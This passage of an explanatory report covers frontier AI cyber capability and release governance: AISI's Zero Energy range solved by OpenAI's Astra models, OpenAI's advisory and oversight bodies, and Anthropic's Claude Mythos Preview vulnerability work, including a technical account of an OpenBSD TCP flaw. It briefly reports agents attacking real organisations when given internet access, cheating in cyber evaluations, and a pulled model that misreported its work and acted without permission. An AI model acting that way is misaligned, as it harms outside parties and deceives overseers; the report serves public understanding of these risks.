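The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol later got the best result on The Last Ones, ahead of Claude Mythos 5. By then AISI was building harder ranges. The hardest, "Zero Energy", took five months to design, build and secure, and AISI expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had solved it.

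Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no route deliberately planted for the agent to find. AISI built it with SpecterOps and tried to follow good defensive practice. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ that advises on cyber defence, reviewed the design. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports second-hand that the reviewers found no complete route to the goal. An agent that solves Zero Energy has therefore found a route that the designers did not know about.

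The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* describes separate installations of Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions, for the company's corporate, management and research networks. Taking over one therefore shouldn't automatically give an intruder control of the others. Administrators use a dedicated workstation for sensitive work to keep their passwords off ordinary office machines. The network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, making it harder for an intruder to alter messages or pose as another machine. Staff use single sign-on, and endpoint protection software automatically checks each machine for malicious activity.

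The agent started on a Kali Linux machine with access to the network but no login details. To succeed, it had to recover the password hash of the main administrator account in the research network. A hash is a scrambled form of a password, and an attacker can often use a Windows hash to log in without learning the password. AISI told the agent the goal but gave it no hints.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although AISI said it might succeed with more time, more computing power or a different setup, according to Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026). By the Wilson method, the true success rate behind 12 successes in 12 runs could be as low as about 76%. The corresponding lower limits for the two Mythos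 checkpoints were about 11% and 31%, on a much easier network.

GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both cost roughly $10 to $11 per hour, so the newer model was cheaper mainly because it finished sooner. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. At the median cost, $10,000 would pay for about 60 runs, so the price of computing would not stop many criminals who had a version of the model without safeguards.

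AISI also found it striking that the models formed hypotheses about the defended services, designed experiments to test them and combined what they learned from different systems. When existing tools didn't work, the models repaired them or wrote new ones. They drew on knowledge of network protocols, cryptography and operating system internals. AISI had not seen such behaviour on its earlier ranges, but each of those had a planted attack route, which gave models less reason to do original research.

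AISI gave the models no internet access. In some earlier runs, it had deliberately allowed access, and agents acted against real organisations. AISI also monitored what the models did, according to Curs de Guvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. These precautions help prevent harm to outsiders and false successes. In July, AISI had reported cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, and a model with internet access might look for an answer outside the simulated network.

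### How far the result applies to real networks

A configuration mistake in the range's router let the models disguise traffic from their own machine as internal network traffic. This meant they could reach protected internal services, including the servers that check logins, without first breaking into an outward-facing machine. AISI's review had missed the mistake, according to Diario TI. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI as calling this starting point "assumed compromise", although the models still had no login details.

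In the hospital example, this is as if someone else had already exploited the file server. The result is therefore much better evidence of what the models can do inside a network than of whether they can get in. It still matters, because real networks also contain mistakes that their owners have missed, and a stolen password or a careless employee can give an intruder a similar start. AISI plans to isolate the network better and test models from both outside and inside it, which should show how much the mistake helped.

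Some Windows protections were also missing. AISI had turned off virtualisation-based security, which isolates sensitive parts of Windows from the rest of it, because it worked poorly on a simulated machine. This also disabled Credential Guard, which protects login secrets in a machine's memory. Stealing such secrets is a common way to move through a network, so Credential Guard might have closed some routes or slowed the models down. The range's security updates dated from before September 2026, so they were more than two months old when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

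The network had automatic endpoint protection, but no security team watched for alerts and no person or AI system responded to them. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra lasted 15 hours, long enough for a competent team to notice strange logins and disconnect the attacker's machine. The models also had little reason to avoid detection, so the test can't show whether they would have succeeded if they had needed to. A more cautious agent might have taken longer or missed the route.

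The range was small, and all of its systems ran on the company's own premises. AISI noted that this is now unusual, because most organisations use cloud services to manage accounts and security. It's unclear whether a typical company would be easier or harder to attack than Zero Energy. Cloud services would add defences that Zero Energy did not have, and a larger network would take longer to explore, but a real company also gives attackers more openings through staff who can be tricked and outdated systems.

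AISI tested the models without their cyber safeguards, as OpenAI did in its own threshold tests, so the result doesn't show what an ordinary customer could achieve. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports OpenAI's response that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released model had stricter protections against high-risk cyber requests.

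Other features of the test could have made the models look weaker than they are. According to AISI, the models might have done better with a bigger budget, improved software around them or some human guidance. AISI also didn't test how much more a human attacker could do with their help. An experienced criminal working with GPT-6.2 Astra might get further than the model does alone, for example by choosing which machine to attack or telling it to avoid actions that would raise an alarm.

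AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet its Critical threshold. The results fit one of the threshold's two conditions fairly well, because the models worked out a new attack on a defended network when given only a goal. But that condition also requires an attack from start to finish against hardened targets. Because of the router mistake, the attack skipped part of the start. The missing protections make it debatable how hardened the network was, which also makes the result easier to reconcile with Irregular's finding that GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

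SpecterOps has a commercial connection to OpenAI, whose models did so well. In June 2026 it announced that it would work with OpenAI through Daybreak, the company's programme for cyber defenders. AISI ran the test itself, and the older OpenAI model failed on the same network, so the connection isn't evidence that the result was wrong. It is still a reason to test other companies' models, which AISI says it expects to do on Zero Energy.

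### The National Cyber Security Centre's conclusions

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, called the result a significant step up in ability. But Infosecurity Magazine quotes him as saying that the results are not proof that AI can "reliably compromise any hardened organization today", nor evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

His main conclusion was that, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees, it was possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own. This goes beyond what AISI tested, because it depends on how real companies compare with the range. Haigh argued that Zero Energy may be better protected than many of them. That is plausible for companies with old software and no security team, but the NCSC's claim covers only "some share" of networks and gives no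 figure.

Haigh advised organisations to treat any cyber risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, partly because he expects open-weight models to match Astra's cyber ability during 2027. He told them to take systems off the internet if they don't need to be online, and to fix flaws in the rest within hours rather than days. He said they should replace or disconnect internet-facing systems that they can't update or monitor, and assume until then that an intruder may already be inside. He also recommended continuous monitoring, protection for administrator accounts and rehearsals for recovering from an attack.

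Haigh acknowledged that none of this advice is new. Much of it addresses the conditions that favoured the models in the test. Installing updates promptly would close known flaws, and constant monitoring would make a 15-hour intrusion riskier for the attacker. According to Diario TI, Haigh warned that such attacks would be detectable, but that detection helps only if defenders react in time. A company that received an alert on Friday evening and read it on Monday would have been too late to stop a typical run by either Astra model.

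### How quickly models are taking on longer tasks

AISI also tracks progress on a set of shorter cyber tasks. It estimates how long a human expert would need for each one, then finds the longest tasks a model can complete with a given reliability. The expert time for those tasks is the model's time horizon. A model with an 80% time horizon of one hour would succeed about 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert an hour.

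In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, at both 50% and 80% reliability. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* repeated the figure in December. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that by February 2026, AISI had shortened its estimate for 80% reliability to 4.7 months, measured from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. A one-hour horizon would grow to nearly three hours in a year if it doubled every eight months, and to nearly six if it doubled every 4.7 months.

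Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* quotes AISI as saying it was unclear whether this was the start of a new, faster trend. The two models appeared within weeks of each other, so their results could also reflect a single jump followed by slower progress. According to Curs de Guvernare, AISI said in December that progress during 2026 had exceeded its forecasts even though it kept raising them. That points to continued rapid progress but doesn't establish a new doubling time. Success on Zero Energy doesn't establish one either, because a single range is only one task.

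The 4.7-month estimate also depends on a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times as many. AISI has found that raising such limits changes which tasks agents can solve and how fast the best models appear to improve.

Zero Energy took slightly longer to build than the 4.7 months in which the length of tasks doubled, and AISI has said models may outgrow new ranges before it finishes them. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends adding active defenders to such tests, so that the agent has to avoid detection as well as find a route. Evasion was the area where Irregular found almost no difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

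## OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council and the bodies that decide on release

On 10 December 2025, OpenAI announced the Frontier Risk Council, a standing group of advisers to help with questions that follow testing, such as whether to release a model and what its users may do with it. OpenAI said experienced cyber defenders and security practitioners on the council would work with its own teams, first on cybersecurity and later on other areas. Members would advise on the boundary between "useful, responsible capability and potential misuse", and OpenAI said it would apply what it learned to its evaluations and safeguards.

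In practice, OpenAI has to set that boundary through a series of small decisions about how far the model should go and for whom. For example, the maker of the hospitals' file server might ask a model to explain a crash, then to write a file that triggers it, then to build an exploit that takes over a test machine.

### What OpenAI has published about the council

OpenAI promised to share more soon. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have named any members, described a meeting, published any of the council's advice or credited the council with any effect on a release. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) covered the plan the day OpenAI announced it, but there seems to have been no later news of it.

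The council may still be working in private. Security experts often advise companies under confidentiality agreements, and people known to have studied an unreleased model's ability to carry out cyberattacks could become targets. OpenAI may instead have dropped the idea, or it may get similar advice from the defenders in the trusted access programme it announced in the same post.

Confidentiality would better explain why the council's members are unnamed than why OpenAI has given no other information. OpenAI could say how often the council meets and what kinds of question it discusses without identifying anyone or revealing a flaw. The company was more open about another group of advisers. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), published two months before the company announced the Frontier Risk Council, introduced the well-being council's members and explained how they would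 work with the company. OpenAI had already consulted many of them informally, for example about parental controls.

### From a test result to a release at OpenAI

The council's announced role is only to advise. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out who decides on release. The latest published version appears to be from April 2025, and OpenAI was rewriting it in August 2026.

Suppose a new OpenAI model can find flaws like the one in the file server and write exploits for them. Under the framework, OpenAI would take it through these steps before release:

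1. Staff run automated tests and write up the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, reads the report. It can find that the model has crossed a threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for more evidence, such as tests by human experts.
3. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. This covers the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, how well they work and how much risk remains.
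4. The group recommends release, asks for more tests of the safeguards, or recommends better safeguards or different release conditions.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive has designated, makes the final decision.
6. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

If a model looks likely to cross a threshold, OpenAI starts work on the safeguards before the group has reached a finding.

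The Safety Advisory Group has a fixed place in this process but only advises. The chief executive or a designee appoints its members and chair to one-year terms and can reappoint them. A member who often recommends delaying launches therefore depends for reappointment on the person whose launches are being delayed. OpenAI also states that its leadership can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster".

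The group has some influence over the outcome. It approves the threat models behind the thresholds and decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. OpenAI also records the group's decisions and reasons, so if the chief executive overruled it, there would be a record that the board's committee could ask to see. Employees can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for highly sensitive information.

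OpenAI promises the public less information. For major releases, it says it will publish the scope of its tests, the results for each type of risk and its reasons for going ahead, though it can redact or summarise these. It doesn't promise to publish the group's recommendation, so outsiders might never find out if the chief executive released the exploit-writing model against the group's advice.

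The Frontier Risk Council would most naturally affect a release through the Safety Advisory Group, which can ask independent experts for their opinion of the evidence. But the group doesn't have to ask, and the experts' answer is only one part of what it considers. The rules did not become firmer after OpenAI announced the council. More than five months later, on 28 May, the company published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit legal requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). The framework states only that OpenAI "may" seek outside opinions, and it does not mention the council.

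The newer framework is stricter in other ways. It covers the risk of a single incident that could kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, which is far below the Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm. OpenAI commits not to release a model if the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, though the company still decides for itself what that level is. If it judges the risk acceptable, it must document its reasoning and what could foreseeably invalidate it. For the exploit-writing model, that might be a new jailbreak that gets past the filters. In the EU, the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees these risks.

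### Who prepares the evidence

The quality of the reports the Safety Advisory Group receives limits how well it can do its work. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) summarised the report and added OpenAI's denial. A spokesperson said that the team still existed and that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

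The two accounts agree on much of the new arrangement. Separate senior staff are responsible for cyber and biological risk, and nobody appears to have lost a job. Constantin objected that no single team now had a full view of the risks. This could matter because a biology specialist could easily miss that a model's hacking skill undermines the monitoring of other dangers. But if all the specialists report to Jain, she can combine their findings, so the reorganisation alone is weak evidence that OpenAI assesses risk less carefully.

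Short deadlines strain this process more than its formal structure does. OpenAI announced on 7 August that Astra might be Critical, a conclusion it had reached only the night before, after a few days of evaluations. The Preparedness Framework has a fast track for urgent cases, in which the Safety Advisory Group works with leadership on an immediate response. Outside advisers could contribute at that speed only if they already had clearance and access to the test results. A council that met every few months would probably learn of the decision after it was made.

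OpenAI has also started to make some safety decisions earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues for requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) continues. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system's risks are acceptable, as in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI called this an aspiration and was still writing the rules.

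This change matters for a model that can hack, because it could break out of the laboratory before anyone decides whether to release it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes safeguards for research, internal use and outside release. Under it, staff "may" review their determinations with the Safety Advisory Group, overseen by the board's committee. Because the wording is "may", it is unclear which of the earlier decisions the group sees.

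### The board's Safety and Security Committee

The Safety and Security Committee is the body best placed to challenge OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but it was not independent of him at first. When OpenAI (2024) announced the committee in May 2024, Altman was one of the four directors leading it. The committee had 90 days to make recommendations to the full board. IT Brew's *OpenAI’s new safety board is mostly OpenAI executives* (2024) reported criticism that insiders dominated it. Two leaders of OpenAI's long-term safety research, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had just left, and Leike had complained publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

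That September, OpenAI made the committee an independent body of the board, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University (*An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024). This answered the most obvious objection to the earlier arrangement, that a chief executive can't credibly supervise his own release decisions.

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it separated the committee further from the business. The committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Fortune (2025) reported that Kolter would not sit on the for-profit board but could attend all its meetings and see the information it received about AI safety decisions. These terms are part of an agreement between OpenAI and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, which also requires safety and security decisions to come before financial considerations.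 Kolter said his committee would keep its existing powers. Its members at the time included Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command.

The committee can require reports from OpenAI's leadership and review the leadership's decisions, and the board can require a different course of action. These powers are much stronger than an advisory council's, but outsiders can't easily tell how the committee uses them. Kolter said in 2025 that the committee could ask for a release to be delayed until certain protections were in place, but he wouldn't say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential.

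In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. Christiano led alignment research (work on making AI systems act as people intend) at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He then founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and later evaluated frontier models for the US government. He can attend meetings of the for-profit board but cannot vote. He kept his government post but agreed not to take part in its model evaluations or in any of its matters concerning OpenAI.

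In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The appointment makes it harder to argue that OpenAI picks only people who agree with it. But the committee is hard to judge by Christiano's standard while its work remains secret.

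Later that month, OpenAI did cancel the release of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which Jain explained the decision. In tests, the model had been less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and had pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. The cancellation shows that OpenAI can stop a release without an outside veto. It is weaker evidence of what the company would do with a dangerous model that was likely to sell well, because a model that misleads its users is also a worse product, and Altman described the cancellation as part of the normal course of business.

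### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Other developers also combine internal review with some form of oversight. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, lists accountability among the features these policies share. The policies differ in whose approval a release needs and who only has to be told about it.

The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy left the decision on release to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy. Staff gave them a report on the model's abilities and, if the model needed stronger protection, another on its safeguards. If the two decided to go ahead, they had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before release. The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can choose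 a majority of its directors.

Anthropic therefore had to inform the board and the Trust but did not need their consent. The board could still have stepped in, since it can replace the chief executive. The Trust exerts influence more slowly, mainly by choosing directors, so it is poorly placed to stop a release planned for the following week.

Anthropic's regular Risk Reports also let outsiders follow its reasoning between releases. But the policy has no cyber threshold, so finding that a Claude model can write exploits does not automatically trigger a formal decision.

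Google DeepMind's 2025 framework has a stricter rule on paper. Once a model reaches one of the company's critical capability levels, the company can make it generally available only after an internal governance body judges the safety case adequate. The February 2025 version gave three examples of such bodies: the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. Unlike OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, these bodies are internal and their approval is a condition of release, so the people who approve the safety case work for the company that wants to release the model.

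| Body | Who chooses its members | What it sees | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council | Not announced | Not announced | Advice only |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or designee | Capabilities and Safeguards Reports | Recommends |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | OpenAI Foundation's board | Company processes and any reports it requires | Reviews; the board can reverse |
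| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board chooses the chief executive; the officer is an employee | Reports on abilities and safeguards | Decide |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Existing trustees | The decision and the evidence for it | None directly; can choose most directors |
| Google DeepMind's internal councils | Google | The safety case | Must approve |

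The duty to publish generally falls on the company. The published policies do not require the advisory and oversight bodies to release their own opinions, so when a company announces that it has reviewed a model's risks, readers cannot tell whether the reviewers disagreed.

### What practising defenders could add

Practitioners know what normal defensive work looks like. Someone who extracts password hashes from a company's servers at two in the morning may be a thief, or a tester working under contract outside office hours. An engineer might ask to run the same exploit fifty times to check that a patch works on every version of the file server, even though the request looks aggressive. A developer without this experience might block both activities, or allow them for anyone who uses the right professional terms.

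Defenders can also correct a developer's assumptions about its customers' security. In December 2025, Axios quoted OpenAI's Fouad Matin as saying that brute-force attacks that rely on a model working for a long time would be caught "pretty easily" in any defended environment. That may be true of a bank with a security team on duty all night, but a practitioner from a small hospital could have told OpenAI how many networks nobody monitors outside working hours.

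Tests can't easily replace this kind of advice. ExploitGym can measure whether a model turns a crash into an exploit, but not whether defenders need it to do so several times a day. The developer can restrict exploit writing with little effect on honest users if defenders rarely need it, but if they need it that often, refusals will seriously hinder their work in ways the developer won't see in its safety results.

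Practitioners know today's attacks but may be no better than anyone else at predicting what a model can do next year. They may also have a stake in who gets access. An adviser from a security company with early access to a strong model might favour strict limits for everyone else, because early access gives the company an advantage over competitors. An independent researcher might argue for wide access, also out of self-interest. A council with several kinds of member would reduce this problem, but outsiders can't check the mix at OpenAI without knowing who the members are.

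### Why advice may not be enough

A company that chooses its own advisers can choose people who are likely to agree with it, and it also decides what to show them. If OpenAI asked the council whether a filter was too strict but never showed it how well the model could write exploits, the members could give sound advice on the wrong question. Confidentiality makes this harder to correct, because a member who thinks the company is ignoring a serious danger may not be free to say so in public.

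Commercial pressure to release a model is greatest when it is nearly ready. By then the company has spent heavily on training, customers are waiting and competitors may be about to release something similar. OpenAI could easily accept advice to tighten a filter slightly, but a three-month delay could cost it a great deal. Nothing it has announced would let the council insist on such a delay.

Axon, the American company that makes Tasers, is an example from outside the AI industry. In 2022, a majority of its ethics board of outside experts voted against a limited trial of Taser-equipped drones with police. A few weeks later, after a school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced plans to develop such drones to stop mass shootings, including in schools. Nine board members resigned, and the company paused the project.

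The board eventually had an effect, but only because its members were publicly known and could resign in protest. Members of an anonymous council would have much less of this power, because nobody outside the company would notice if they left. One case can't show how often companies overrule their advisers, and the successes of such boards are probably harder to see, since a company that takes good advice early may never announce the plan it dropped.

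A body with the formal power to make a decision can still be unable to make it last. In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its legal right to dismiss Altman as chief executive, but he was back within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. A safety committee that blocked a major release might face similar pressure from employees and investors. Making the council's advice binding would not solve this problem by itself, which is a reason to give a safety body clear support in advance, for example through the agreement with California's attorney general, and to let it explain its reasons in public.

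### Outside checks added in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. An embedded evaluator can look at internal systems and talk to staff, whereas an ordinary outside tester usually gets a nearly finished model for a limited time. Embedded access is especially useful for judging the risk that a model will act outside its instructions, which depends on sandboxes and monitors that customers never see.

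OpenAI has begun to carry out its pledge. On 16 November, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce for a pilot. They will evaluate OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models. Unlike the members of the Frontier Risk Council, these assessors are publicly known, so outsiders can look into their expertise and other sources of income.

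The pilot's rules address several weaknesses of an advisory council. They cover a secure workspace at OpenAI, conversations with employees, dispute resolution, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. They also cover publication, and give the company time to respond to sensitive findings before assessors publish them. The pilot's usefulness will depend heavily on those publication terms. An assessor who finds that a monitor misses one attack in ten should not publish instructions for evading it, but a long delay could keep the public from learning of the weakness until after OpenAI has released the model.

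The assessors examine whether OpenAI's protections work, whereas the council was supposed to advise on what those protections should allow. That advice requires knowledge of defenders' daily work. A perfectly reliable filter could still be bad if it stopped the hospitals' supplier from testing its patch. OpenAI would therefore still need practitioners' advice even if the embedded assessments went well.

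The White House accord that leading AI companies joined in 2026 provides for a board committee on safety and an external auditor. OpenAI already has such a committee, so the auditor would be the bigger change for it. The accord is voluntary, so a company could abandon it without breaking the law. Illinois has passed a law requiring audits, which gives outside review a firmer basis.

An auditor can check more when a company has written its rules precisely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, with risk governance as one of four main areas. The study aimed to establish what the frameworks commit each company to do, which has become more important as legislators build the frameworks into reporting requirements.

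Under OpenAI's rules, an auditor could check whether the Safety Advisory Group received a Capabilities Report before a release, whether someone recorded the group's reasoning, and who made the final decision. But if the rule is only that the company "may" consult outside experts, it can consult nobody and still pass. An audit could therefore confirm that OpenAI had followed its process for the exploit-writing model without showing that any practising defender had seen the evidence.

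Common standards would make such rules easier to compare between companies. According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Developers that write their own standards have an interest in ones they can meet, although they also know the technology best. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI also supports a larger role for the state, with public institutions that can test models before release and support independent assessments. A government tester such as AISI does not depend on the developer for its budget, but it can delay a release only if the law gives it that power or the developer agrees to wait.

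## Claude Mythos Preview and release to selected partners

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a new general-purpose model, and said it did not plan to release it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that the company still lacked safeguards to block its most dangerous output. Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level soon. It gave the model first to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws in that software before attackers had a comparable model.

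Nolan (2026) reported that day that Anthropic feared Claude Mythos Preview would make large-scale AI-driven attacks more likely within the year. The model's system card was 244 pages long. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, it was the first Anthropic had published for a model that was not commercially available.

### What Mythos Preview found

Anthropic claimed that in a few weeks the model had found thousands of zero-days, many of them critical, including some in every major operating system and web browser. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple search procedure. The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and gave the model a short prompt asking it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, ran the program to test its guesses and wrote a report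 that demonstrated any flaw it found. The researchers gave each copy of the model a different file so that they would not get the same bug hundreds of times. Another copy then checked each report and dropped flaws that were real but trivial.

The best-known result is a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security. The flaw is in the code for TCP, the protocol for sending data reliably over a network. A receiving machine can tell the sender which stretches of data have arrived, so the sender resends only the missing ones. OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. When a new acknowledgement arrives, the code deletes any gaps that have been filled and, if the acknowledgement shows that later data is missing, adds a gap to the end of the list. The code checks the end of the acknowledged stretch but not its start.

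That omission is usually harmless. To crash the machine, a single acknowledgement has to delete the only gap and also add a new one, because the code then tries to attach the new gap to an entry that no longer exists. This requires a starting number that is at or below the start of the gap and also above the highest byte acknowledged so far. Normally no number meets both conditions. However, the numbers are 32 bits long and wrap round to zero, so OpenBSD compares two of them by subtracting one from the other and checking whether the result is negative. This works only if they are less than 2³¹ apart. If an attacker picks a starting number about 2³¹ away from both values, the subtraction overflows in both comparisons and the code treats both conditions as true.

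Anyone who could connect to an OpenBSD machine could use this flaw to crash it, but not to take control of it. Carlini and colleagues ran the model on OpenBSD about a thousand times for less than $20,000 and got several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

The model's ability to write exploits is a stronger reason for withholding it. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. It also wrote an exploit for the operating system FreeBSD that gave an attacker with no login details complete control of a file server. Engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked the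 model to find a way into a system overnight and had a finished exploit in the morning. Anthropic did not train the model specifically to write exploits, and attributes the skill to general improvements in coding and reasoning.

Some of the flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found were hard to exploit. It found one in software that separates customers' virtual machines on a shared computer, but could not build a working exploit for it. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg that automated testing tools had missed in five million passes, but Carlini and colleagues thought an attacker would struggle to use it.

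Anthropic expects models like Mythos Preview to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, and compares them to fuzzers, the tools that feed a program malformed input until it crashes. Fuzzers also raised fears of misuse when they were new, and are now a standard part of defence. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because Mythos Preview could often build the exploit as well, a step that still takes an expert when a fuzzer is used. Anthropic argues for a limited release because a careless one could give attackers the advantage until defenders catch up.

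### How Anthropic checked the findings

Most of the flaws were errors in how programs handle memory, partly because a standard tool can easily confirm that a program has read or written memory it shouldn't. The tool doesn't measure how much damage an attacker could do, so Anthropic paid outside security experts to reproduce the flaws and rate their severity.

By April the experts had reviewed 198 reports. They gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases and were within one level of it in 98%. From this, Carlini and colleagues estimated that the remaining findings included over a thousand critical flaws and thousands of high-severity ones.

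A larger review was less favourable. By 22 May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), reviewers had assessed 1,752 flaws in open-source software that the model had rated high or critical. They confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as real, but only 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical, so the model had overrated the severity of about three in ten real flaws. Anthropic applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 flaws the model had rated high or critical and estimated that nearly 3,900 deserved the rating. The claim of thousands of severe flaws remains plausible, but in May it was still largely a projection.

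Outsiders could not examine most of the evidence, because maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws when Anthropic announced the model. So that others could check its claims later, the company published a hash of the details of many findings. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and even a small change to the document changes the code. When Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can confirm that it had them in April. Until then, outsiders cannot tell from a hash whether the flaw is real or serious.

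### Project Glasswing

Anthropic shared Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. The 11 launch partners named alongside Anthropic were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access and could use the model to scan their own code and open-source code. Anthropic expected partners to look for flaws, test compiled programs without the source code, secure laptops and other devices, and carry out penetration tests (authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems).

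Anthropic committed up to $100 million in model usage credits and gave $4 million in cash to open-source security: $2.5 million through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. The two amounts aren't directly comparable, since a dollar of credit presumably costs Anthropic less than a dollar to provide. The credits also pay mainly for finding flaws, while the donations were meant to help maintainers handle the flaw reports.

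Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that a handful of people in a private online forum, outside the selected partners, gained access to the model on the day of the announcement and kept using it regularly. Bloomberg relied on an unnamed person and on documentation. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) adds that the evidence included screenshots and a live demonstration, and that the group reportedly used the model for purposes other than cybersecurity. Anthropic said it was investigating, but does not appear to have confirmed the access or published an outcome. The evidence is fairly strong for an unconfirmed report. If the report is right, access was already hard to control with only about 50 organisations approved.

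On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in more than 15 countries. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) lists power, water, healthcare and communications among the new members' industries. It also cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had received access. Anthropic declined to name the new members, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

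### Findings, confirmed flaws and patches

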